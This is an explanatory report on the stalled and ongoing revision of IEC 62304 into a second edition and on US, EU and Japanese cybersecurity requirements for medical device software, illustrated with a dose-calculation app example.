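*IEC 62304 Ed. 2*, a 2019 paper by Värri, Kranz-Zuppan and de la Cruz, describes the first attempt at a second edition, in which they took part. The team wanted to extend the standard's scope but keep the three safety classes and change little else. Major changes would force companies to retrain their staff, and regulators might reject a text that seemed to make software less safe.

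In Jama Software's 2026 webinar *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Christian Kaestner, who has helped to write the standard since 2013, says that the attempt stalled because key stakeholders could not agree. Risk management may have been one of the disagreements, since Värri and colleagues mentioned that the team was still discussing it. The draft they described required ISO 14971, a medical device standard, only if a software failure could contribute to a hazardous situation.

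The first attempt left a design specification of two or three pages, which now guides the new project. Kaestner says that some national committees dislike it but a majority accepts it, and that the team wants to stay close to it to avoid another failure. The main proposals are therefore likely to survive, even if their wording changes.

### Publication in 2026, 2028 or 2029?

Some companies told their customers to expect the new edition in 2026. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave the date as 12 August and said the final-draft phase had begun on 22 May. A later version of the page moved publication to late 2026 or later. The August date probably comes from an early target. Mannion (2025), in *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, gave August 2026 as the proposed release date but warned that the previous attempt had taken much longer than planned.

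The claim about a final draft does not match IEC's project record, which lists a committee draft for 29 May 2026. In July, the Johner Institute reported that the second committee draft was still a few weeks away. It expected the final draft in 2028 and thought publication, which IEC forecast for October 2028, might slip to 2029.

It is unclear whether the second committee draft has appeared. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on 22 October, cites a July report in which the German engineering association VDE expected the draft in August, but does not mention its release.

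The 2029 estimate seems the most realistic, because a vote and a final draft are still to come and three earlier drafts for vote did not lead to a standard. Working through the comments also takes time. Kaestner and Furlong, in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, estimate that three people discussing 1,500 comments for five minutes each would spend a combined 47 working days (1,500 × 5 × 3 minutes). The second committee draft will attract more comments.

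Kaestner and Furlong expect manufacturers to have a transition period of perhaps three years after publication, depending on the region. In its 2021 draft, IEC advised countries to wait at least three years before making the new edition mandatory. If IEC publishes it in 2029, some manufacturers may not have to follow it until 2032.

### A scope that includes all health software

The 2019 and 2021 drafts both extend the standard from medical device software to all health software. The 2021 draft's examples include hospital information systems, electronic health records and the software that prints patients' wristbands. A wristband with the wrong name could lead a nurse to give one child the dose that the app calculated for another. The British standards body BSI's page for the current project, *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*, gives the same wide scope but does not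 identify the draft it is based on.

According to Kaestner, the second edition is meant to align IEC 62304 with IEC 82304-1. It would apply to hospital information systems directly, not only through IEC 82304-1. Makers of these systems would still need IEC 82304-1 for validation, because neither the 2021 draft nor the BSI text covers it.

Because of the wider scope, the design specification removes the binding references to ISO 14971 and ISO 13485, which were written for medical devices. Mannion points out that device manufacturers will have to follow both standards anyway, because regulators expect it. The maker of a fitness app could manage risk and quality in other ways.

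The new edition would be voluntary for unregulated software, but Värri and colleagues thought hospitals might demand compliance when buying such software. They expected compliance to be hardest for small companies that had never made regulated products.

### Two levels instead of three classes

The 2019 draft kept classes A, B and C, while the 2021 draft used the term "software process rigor level". In the 2025 committee draft, Level I roughly corresponds to class A, and Level II to classes B and C. According to Kaestner and Furlong, software can qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. They stress that the wording may change, and the team is still writing guidance on what "unlikely" and "negligible" mean.

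Controls outside the software would still count. On the 2025 criteria, the earlier examples would probably come out as follows:

| Product | Present class | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-calculation app without a pharmacist's check | C | II | A wrong dose could kill |
| The same app with a very reliable, independent check | B, or A if the remaining risk is acceptable | Probably II | Small errors still reach patients and can make them sick for a day |
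| Program that counts the doses each ward has used | A | I | Nobody uses the figures to treat patients |

The app with the pharmacist's check is harder to classify. A day of sickness is not obviously negligible, so the manufacturer would have to show that small errors are very unlikely. The design specification appears stricter than the criteria on the slides. According to IntuitionLabs, it reserves Level I for software that cannot contribute to a hazardous situation and puts software that implements a risk control in Level II. The app blocks excessive doses, which is a risk control, so it would be in Level II with or without the pharmacist's check.

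Mannion expects the change to be expensive for makers of class B software, because they would have to meet all the requirements for class C. This may be too pessimistic, since the design specification calls for methods "commensurate" with the product, ranging from pair programming, in which two people write code together, to formal reviews. According to the Johner Institute, the German committee has discussed letting manufacturers set out such gradations in the development plan. Manufacturers could then largely recreate classes B and C within Level II, which would save work but also bring back much of the complexity that the two levels are meant to remove.

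Some requirements would become stricter for everyone. For both levels, Kaestner and Furlong list architectural requirements, documented verification methods and a record of how independent the verification was. They also list static code review (examining code without running it) for Level II. The architectural requirements could improve security indirectly, for example by drawing attention to the dose-counting program's account on the record system.

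The 2025 draft also changes the assumption that software will fail. Manufacturers would assume a 100% probability that a defect exists, but could use a lower probability that it causes a failure if they can justify it. The app's rounding error, for example, was in every copy but endangered only very light patients. If manufacturers cannot estimate how often a defect causes a failure, they would have to assume the highest probability level.

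This is more realistic for accidents but could weaken protection against attacks. A manufacturer might show from hospital records that only 1 patient in 10,000 has data that trigger a defect, and argue for Level I. An attacker who can alter the records could trigger the defect for every patient on a ward. Under the present rule, a manufacturer cannot use that argument when choosing the safety class.

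The separate clause on legacy software would also go. The design specification moves its rules to an annex as guidance. Kaestner says this is because some manufacturers have used the clause "to cheat". Mannion reports that the 2025 annex also covers class B products that move up to Level II. Their makers could complete the missing documents when they next change the software, or set priorities according to risk.

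### A security clause or a list of security standards?

The successive drafts have treated security differently:

| Draft | Treatment of security |
|---|---|
| Undated draft in the Johner Institute's comparison | Separate clause 4.4 on security risk management |
| October 2019 | Security risks are part of general risk management; an annex lists useful security standards |
| January 2021 | The risk management clause covers "safety and security"; an annex again lists standards |
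| First committee draft, 2025 | Kaestner and Furlong's slides assign security to IEC 81001-5-1; the design specification suggests an annex on how the standards relate |

The drafts of 2019 and 2021 have no separate security clause, so the institute may be describing the one that failed in 2018.

A separate security clause would be hard to overlook. Without one, the makers of the program that counts doses might stop looking for risks once they found no danger to patients. A binding clause would let an auditor ask them what would happen if someone stole the program's patient data.

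The Johner Institute fears that manufacturers would read such a clause as requiring a second risk management system. The app's manufacturer might then keep two files, with different scales and signed off by different people, and could miss a conflict like the one over expired certificates.

The institute also calls that draft's reference to ISO 27000 misleading. That standard covers information security in organisations, and a company that encrypts all its office laptops can still sell an app that accepts forged messages.

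The 2019 and 2021 drafts deliberately do not duplicate "well-established requirements" from security standards. This is sensible because attack methods change much faster than IEC 62304, which has already been under revision for 12 years. Also, if two standards contained the same requirement and a committee updated only one, manufacturers would not know which to follow.

Värri and colleagues considered several candidates, including the industrial standard IEC 62443-4-1 and Microsoft's model for secure development, but they only suggested some standards and made none mandatory. IEC stated in the 2019 draft that earlier editions had treated risk and quality management the same way. That is only half right, because the current edition makes ISO 14971, the risk management standard, mandatory. The 2019 draft would have required manufacturers to manage security risks, but not to produce a threat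 model or run a penetration test.

The committee could now require IEC 81001-5-1, which did not exist in 2019. That standard covers all health software, so the reason for dropping ISO 14971 does not apply to it. But a binding reference would oblige even the maker of wristband software to buy and apply another standard, and national committees that could not agree on risk management might well reject it. They would be more likely to accept a short requirement to manage security within the existing risk process, with IEC 81001-5-1 as the recommended method. This would also avoid two parallel systems.

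NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) claims that the two levels fit IEC 81001-5-1 better than three classes do. The advantage is hard to see, because the tasks in IEC 81001-5-1 do not depend on the safety class.

### Would the second edition cover deployment?

The drafts would not bring deployment into scope. The 2021 draft and the text on the BSI page keep the 2019 draft's exclusion of everything after release except software maintenance. The 2021 draft's introduction urges manufacturers to keep the user and the use environment in mind, but introductions contain no requirements.

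Two changes in the 2025 draft could still help hospitals. One, according to Kaestner, would require manufacturers to plan what information they will communicate, to whom and when. For example, the app's manufacturer could promise to tell nurses about a dosing error the same day and the IT department about a vulnerable component within two days, though Kaestner mentions no fixed deadlines.

Mannion also reports that manufacturers could use a smaller process for rapid changes "in response to urgent problems". This would help if attackers were already exploiting the app's message library. IntuitionLabs rightly warns that calling a change "maintenance" does not by itself justify less testing.

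### The AI annex

Kaestner and Furlong confirm that the first committee draft adds both requirements for planning AI development and an annex of guidance. Mannion counts three pages on planning and seven in the annex. The planning requirements may be dropped, because IntuitionLabs, citing VDE, reports that the AI annex in a working draft of July 2026 adds no mandatory requirements.

Jama Software says AI is deliberately a small part of the revision. The 2021 draft and the BSI text both exclude data quality and the validation of AI's emergent behaviour. If the manufacturer replaced the app's dosing formulas with a model trained on past prescriptions, the 2025 draft would require it to plan how to develop the model, but checking whether those prescriptions were correct would fall outside the standard.

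## What do regulators require beyond the two standards?

Medical device manufacturers must meet the law wherever they sell, whichever edition of IEC 62304 is in force. Since March 2023, American law has required specific security evidence for connected devices, much of which does not come from IEC 62304 or IEC 82304-1. European law is more general and leaves the details to non-binding guidance.

### What a declaration of conformity proves in the United States

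The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. One route is a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Suppose the dose-calculation app takes this route.

Under section 514(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can recognise a standard, and manufacturers may then declare conformity with it to meet a legal requirement. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) lists the US edition of IEC 62304 among the recognised standards. Recognition applies to a specific version and sometimes only to certain clauses, so manufacturers should check the FDA's database before declaring conformity.

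According to the FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018), even a recognized standard is mandatory for submissions only if a regulation incorporates it by reference. The FDA incorporated ISO 13485, the quality management standard, in a regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026, but it only encourages manufacturers to consider IEC 62304.

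A declaration of conformity is a short document that names the responsible company, the product and the standards, gives the FDA's recognition number for each standard, and states that the device conforms. The manufacturer certifies that it has met every requirement and completed all the testing that the standard calls for. If the app's team had skipped verifying one software unit, the manufacturer could not submit a declaration for IEC 62304, but it could still describe how it used the standard and provide other evidence.

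The main benefit of declaring conformity to a standard is less paperwork, because the manufacturer does not have to send the FDA the underlying test data. The manufacturer must still keep the data, because the FDA can ask for them. Falsifying a declaration is a prohibited act, and a device that does not fully conform to the declared standard is legally "adulterated".

Even a truthful declaration proves little about security. The manufacturer makes it, although an outside laboratory may have done the tests. The FDA also says that standards generally satisfy only part of a submission. For the app, the declaration would support the claim that the team had assigned a safety class, tested every requirement and controlled its versions, but it would not show that the app rejects a fake record system, because IEC 62304 does not require that.

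### The duties in section 524B

Congress added section 524B to the same act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant them to go online. The app runs on tablets with Wi-Fi, so if it is a medical device, it is almost certainly a cyber device.

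A manufacturer that submits a cyber device for review must:

- provide a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after release "in a reasonable time", including coordinated disclosure;
- maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure;
- make updates and patches available after release;
- provide an SBOM that includes commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

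The law requires manufacturers to release patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a "reasonably justified regular cycle". They must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, without waiting for the next cycle. A risk is uncontrolled if inadequate protections leave an unacceptable risk of harm to patients.

The fault in the app's message library would need the faster response because anyone on the hospital's network could use it to change doses. A fault that only revealed the app's version number to an outsider could probably wait for the next regular update.

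The law is stricter than IEC 62304, which sets no deadlines, but it does not specify a number of days either. The FDA says the update cycle should depend largely on risk. A connected thermometer may need less frequent updates than a surgical robot, unless an attacker could use the thermometer to reach other devices. The manufacturer must justify the cycle it chooses, and a reviewer can challenge that choice before the product goes on sale.

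"Related systems" include update servers, connections to hospital networks and other software that the manufacturer controls. The app's manufacturer would therefore have reason to examine its class A reporting program too.

The FDA can reject a submission because of poor security. In its example, software for a central nursing station lacks the encryption needed to protect its alarms against a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer cannot provide adequate data, the FDA would probably decide that the product is not substantially equivalent to the older product it is compared with. Failing to maintain the required security processes or provide patches is a prohibited act.

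The duties in section 524B apply only when a manufacturer makes a submission. The desktop dose calculator from 2003 could therefore remain on sale without an SBOM until the manufacturer made a change that required a new submission. The FDA accepts shorter documentation for changes unlikely to affect security, which might include a new dosing formula but would not include a new login. The shorter version must still include the SBOM and the plan for handling vulnerabilities, although the manufacturer can refer to a plan it has already submitted.

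### What the FDA expects that IEC 62304 does not produce

The FDA's guidance of 3 February 2026 replaced a version from June 2025. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* that the new version replaces references to the old quality regulation with references to its successor. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can use another approach that satisfies the law. But it explains what evidence the FDA generally considers necessary under section 524B, so a manufacturer that leaves something out should have a good reason.

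The FDA guidance addresses the deployment setting much more directly than IEC 62304 or IEC 82304-1. It describes hospital networks as "inherently hostile" and recommends assuming that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. Manufacturers cannot foresee every network, but they should control the risks in the least secure one they expect.

For the app, this would mean more tests. The earlier test with a fake record system tried only false, expired and missing certificates. An attacker who controls the network might record a genuine message with a patient's normal kidney result and resend it the next day, after their kidneys have failed. The 48-hour rule would not catch it, because the result would be only a day old. The manufacturer would need to show that the encrypted connection rejects repeated messages.

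The FDA also recommends a security risk assessment separate from the safety risk assessment. Manufacturers can't calculate how likely a cyber incident is from historical data or models, so they should assess how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness. The amount of documentation depends on the cybersecurity risk, not the software's risk level. This avoids a problem with IEC 62304's safety classes, which can give the lightest requirements to a program full of patient data.

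The submission should include the following evidence, which IEC 62304 does not produce or produces only in part:

- **Threat model.** It covers the whole system, including suppliers, installation, updates and disposal, and states the assumptions about the hospital's network.
- **Security risk assessment.** It explains how the manufacturer scored each risk before and after adding protections, and which risks it accepts.
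- **Architecture views.** These diagrams and explanations show the whole system, how an attack could harm several patients at once, how updates reach the device, and how the manufacturer protects functions that affect safety.
- **SBOM with support information.** A computer must be able to read the list. It includes components inside other components, and the manufacturer adds each component's level of support and end-of-support date.
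- **Known vulnerabilities.** For each one, the manufacturer explains how it found the vulnerability, what the risks are and how it controls them.
- **Security assessment of remaining faults.** IEC 62304 already requires an evaluation of known faults for classes B and C, but not of what an attacker could do with them.
- **Security test reports.** They cover malformed input, known vulnerabilities, hard-coded passwords and penetration testing, among other things. The penetration test report gives the testers' expertise and independence, and the scope, duration, methods and results of the test.
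- **Security information for users.** This includes network connections, secure settings, logs, backups, the SBOM and the expected end of support.
- **Cybersecurity management plan.** It names the people responsible, the sources they monitor and the timetable for patches.
- **Patch measurements.** The manufacturer reports the share of known vulnerabilities it has patched, how long each patch took to develop, and how long it took to reach devices in use.

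The view of harm to several patients would be especially useful for the app, because a safety analysis usually follows one wrong dose to one patient. An attacker who altered the dosing table on the manufacturer's update server could affect 300 hospitals in one night, and the view would have to show what prevents this.

The security assessment of remaining faults matters because an attacker can trigger a rare fault at will. For example, if a particular message freezes the app, an attacker could send it every few seconds to keep the app frozen all night.

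The patch measurements could reveal delays that neither standard does, such as the 102 days that the hospital's tablets went without an update. But the FDA suggests averages when there are several vulnerabilities, and these can hide the worst cases. If 290 of 300 hospitals install a patch after 10 days and the other ten take 300 days, the average is less than 20 days.

Manufacturers may also transfer some risks to users, but only if they explain the risks and users can manage them. The FDA suggests including the tasks users must do to manage these risks in usability tests. For example, if a hospital has to renew the app's certificate every year, the manufacturer should test whether an IT technician can do so from the instructions, which a validation with 20 nurses would not show.

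The FDA names IEC 81001-5-1, which covers threat modelling and penetration testing, as a possible framework for secure development, and says it may partly meet the recommendations on testing. A manufacturer that follows the standard would have much of the evidence the FDA asks for, but would still need to prepare the software bill of materials (SBOM), the architecture views and the patch measurements.

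### European law and the guidance MDCG 2019-16

The security requirements in Annex I of the EU's medical device regulation are much less detailed. Freyer, Jahed and colleagues (2024) summarise them in *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* as two broad duties: manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art and protect it against unauthorised access. The regulation does not define the state of the art.

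This wording can cover new attacks without an amendment. But a small company cannot tell from it whether the app needs a penetration test or how soon the company must fix the message library.

The Medical Device Coordination Group explains the duties in its guidance MDCG 2019-16, which is also non-binding and was last revised in July 2020. The guidance covers secure design, risk management, minimum requirements for the IT environment, and instructions for users. The group says devices should be secure on their own, because the regulation does not cover requirements for the operating environment. So the app's manufacturer should not rely entirely on the hospital to encrypt its wireless network.

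*Cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in the EU and US* (Ostermann, Mathias and colleagues, 2025) finds the guidance uneven. The guidance explains risk management in detail but covers the principles of secure design only superficially. Its requirements for user instructions are very detailed, while its technical requirements are vague. It only recommends penetration tests, but notified bodies often treat them as mandatory, so a manufacturer that skips them could have trouble with its assessor.

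**Harmonised standards.** A European standard gives a presumption of conformity if the EU's Official Journal cites it for the relevant regulation. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses. According to Freyer and colleagues, the European version of ISO 14971 has been harmonised.

Secondary sources disagree on whether EN 62304, the European version of IEC 62304, is harmonised under the current regulation. Before claiming a presumption of conformity based on EN 62304, EN 82304-1 or EN IEC 81001-5-1, a manufacturer should check the current list in the Official Journal. It should check which edition is cited and under which law, because a citation under the older medical device directives does not count for the regulation.

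The disputed status of EN 62304 does not matter much for security, because the standard requires so little on the subject. Citation of EN IEC 81001-5-1 would be more useful, because that standard specifies the tasks that the law leaves open. Without a citation, a manufacturer can still use any of the three standards to support its case, but it has to show the assessor how following it meets the law.

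**Software outside medical device law.** The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a general law for products with digital elements. Ostermann and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the medical device regulation takes precedence over this act. If the app were not a medical device, the act might apply instead, so the manufacturer might still have security duties.

### Japan and other countries

Japan relies on a security standard more directly. Its regulator, PMDA, applies JIS T 81001-5-1, the national version of IEC 81001-5-1, to the cybersecurity requirements for medical devices. The exception for devices with no external connection would not cover the app, because it reads patient data over a wireless network. A manufacturer that already follows the international standard has probably done much of the work needed to comply in Japan.

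Other countries differ in how far their laws cover cybersecurity. According to Freyer and colleagues, whose searches ended in September 2024, Canada's medical device regulations do not mention it, but the health ministry covers it in guidance. Australia's regulations include high-level security requirements. Singapore recommends managing security risks under ISO 14971, and South Korea has a non-binding guideline. The British regulator's document set out plans for future rules but no requirements.

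The app's manufacturer could use the same threat model in all these countries, but it would still have to find out which documents each regulator wants.

### How complete is the American and European guidance?

Ostermann and colleagues compared MDCG 2019-16 and the FDA's guidance with a checklist of 73 security requirements taken from international standards and from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A cybersecurity expert wrote the first draft of the checklist, and two experts on medical device regulation reviewed it. The team added eight requirements after studying a new standard on connected clinical devices.

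They divided the checklist into 12 areas. They then extracted 156 requirements from the European guidance and 141 from the American guidance, and excluded those on documentation, leaving 117 and 112. They counted a checklist item only if the guidance mentioned it explicitly, and rated the coverage of each area on a three-point scale.

| Coverage | MDCG 2019-16 | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Passwords, testing, risk management | Passwords, testing, risk management |
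| Partial | Data protection and privacy, architecture | Data protection and privacy, resilience, authentication and access control, third-party components |
| Larger gaps | Authentication and access control, cryptography, source code and software development | Networks |

The FDA's guidance did better overall. For example, it explains the SBOM and the handling of third-party components in more detail. Both documents mix general principles with very specific instructions, so a manufacturer may find it hard to tell what applies to its product.

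To find out whether the guidance could prevent real problems, Ostermann and colleagues checked whether either document called for measures against each entry on two lists. One list contained examples of vulnerabilities from ten advisories by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The other contained the ten most common types of weakness in medical devices, from the purchasing study by Bracciale and colleagues.

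Both documents covered most of the vulnerabilities. The European guidance did not explicitly cover three, all because they involved hard-coded credentials, meaning login details written permanently into a program. The guidance forbids hard-coded passwords but does not mention other credentials, such as keys. A sensible developer would probably apply the rule to those too.

The guidance had more gaps in its coverage of the types of weakness. The European guidance covered five of the ten types only implicitly. For the FDA's guidance, the results section gives that number as three (information exposure, poor checking of input, and unrestricted uploads of dangerous files), but the discussion gives it as two.

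Poor input checking makes the app's message library vulnerable to a very long patient name. The European guidance contains no instruction to clean or reject such input, but the FDA's 2026 guidance recommends tests with malformed and unexpected input, which could expose the fault. Implicit coverage can therefore still be useful.

The comparison by Ostermann and colleagues is limited because they sorted the requirements by judgement and used the FDA's guidance of September 2023, which the agency has since replaced. Some of the gaps they report do not match the current text. They write that neither document goes further on supply-chain security or decommissioning, but the 2026 guidance recommends that threat models cover both. They also criticise the FDA's lack of attention to network security. The FDA's advice to treat hospital networks as hostile is demanding, but it does not specify how to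 build a secure connection.

The incident mapping shows that the two documents mention suitable measures, but not that manufacturers who read the guidance made safer devices. Some of the vulnerabilities are older than both documents. Ostermann and colleagues conclude that good guidance is not enough if manufacturers fail to follow it, and suggest considering fines for gross misconduct.

### How should a manufacturer weigh security risks against medical benefits?

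Manufacturers usually have to show that a device's benefits outweigh its risks before they can sell it. Freyer and colleagues reviewed what regulators and standards say about including cybersecurity in this benefit-risk analysis. They searched ten databases, covering the EU and six countries, and included 16 of the 150 documents they found. They also included 18 of another 30 documents found through references and expert interviews. The abstract wrongly implies that all 34 came from the first 150.

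Freyer and colleagues reviewed 34 documents: 4 regulations, 5 standards, 6 technical reports and 19 guidance documents. Of these, 23 discussed cybersecurity in connection with benefit-risk analysis, but only 8 offered a method or example. Four of the eight were not designed specifically for cybersecurity. The reviewers found that IEC 82304-1 gives no details on this analysis. They did not review IEC 62304.

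The documents also differ on which risks and benefits to compare. Under some, the manufacturer weighs all the remaining risks against the device's medical benefits. Under the American documents AAMI TIR57 and SW96, it also compares each unacceptable security risk with the benefit of the feature that creates it. In an example from TIR57, a manufacturer whose device could expose personal data should ask whether storing the data on the device is worth that risk, rather than justify the exposure by the lives the device saves.

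This is a stricter test for the app, which keeps patient data on the tablet for 24 hours so that nurses can calculate doses if the network fails. If the hospital's network has never been down for more than two hours, keeping the data for 24 hours adds risk with little benefit. The theft of a few names might look minor compared with all the overdoses the app prevents, but the manufacturer could delete the data sooner and the app would still prevent almost all of them.

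An overall comparison is still necessary, because several small risks can add up to a large one. The documents also differ on this, with some requiring a benefit-risk analysis only if an unacceptable risk remains and others requiring one for every device. Doing both comparisons seems sensible, but the manufacturer still has no way to put a number on the chance of an attack.

The review is limited because it covered only guidance available in English and relied on one researcher to screen the full texts and extract the data. It examined only documents, so it does not show how manufacturers make these decisions in practice.

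### Where the app's security evidence comes from

The table is for an app that the manufacturer sells as a medical device in the United States. IEC 62304 and IEC 82304-1 account for 6 of the 15 items. "Law alone" means none of the standards discussed here requires the item in that form, and "FDA guidance alone" means the item is only a recommendation.

| Evidence for the app | Source | Limit or addition |
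|---|---|---|
| Tests of security requirements | IEC 62304 | Only for requirements that the manufacturer has written |
| Names, makers and versions of SOUP | IEC 62304 | May miss a library inside the message library |
| Problem reports and controlled corrections | IEC 62304 | No deadline |
| Initial security risk assessment | IEC 82304-1 | No prescribed method |
| Validation of security use requirements | IEC 82304-1 | Need not include an attempted attack |
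| Security and network information for the hospital | IEC 82304-1 | The FDA recommends more detail, such as logs and the end of support |
| Threat model | Another standard: IEC 81001-5-1 | The FDA recommends assuming a hostile hospital network |
| Vulnerability and penetration tests | Another standard: IEC 81001-5-1 | The FDA recommends reporting their scope, duration and independence |
| Procedure for vulnerability reports from outsiders | Another standard: IEC 81001-5-1 | Section 524B also requires a plan for coordinated disclosure |
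| Security risk management report | Another standard: ANSI/AAMI SW96 | The FDA also expects the SBOM and threat model in it |
| Benefit-risk analysis that includes security | Another standard: ISO 14971 | No specific method for security |
| SBOM | Law alone: section 524B | The FDA recommends adding support dates |
| Patches for critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible | Law alone: section 524B | No fixed number of days |
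| Four architecture views | FDA guidance alone | The manufacturer can explain why it left one out |
| Measurements of patching speed | FDA guidance alone | Averages can hide slow hospitals |
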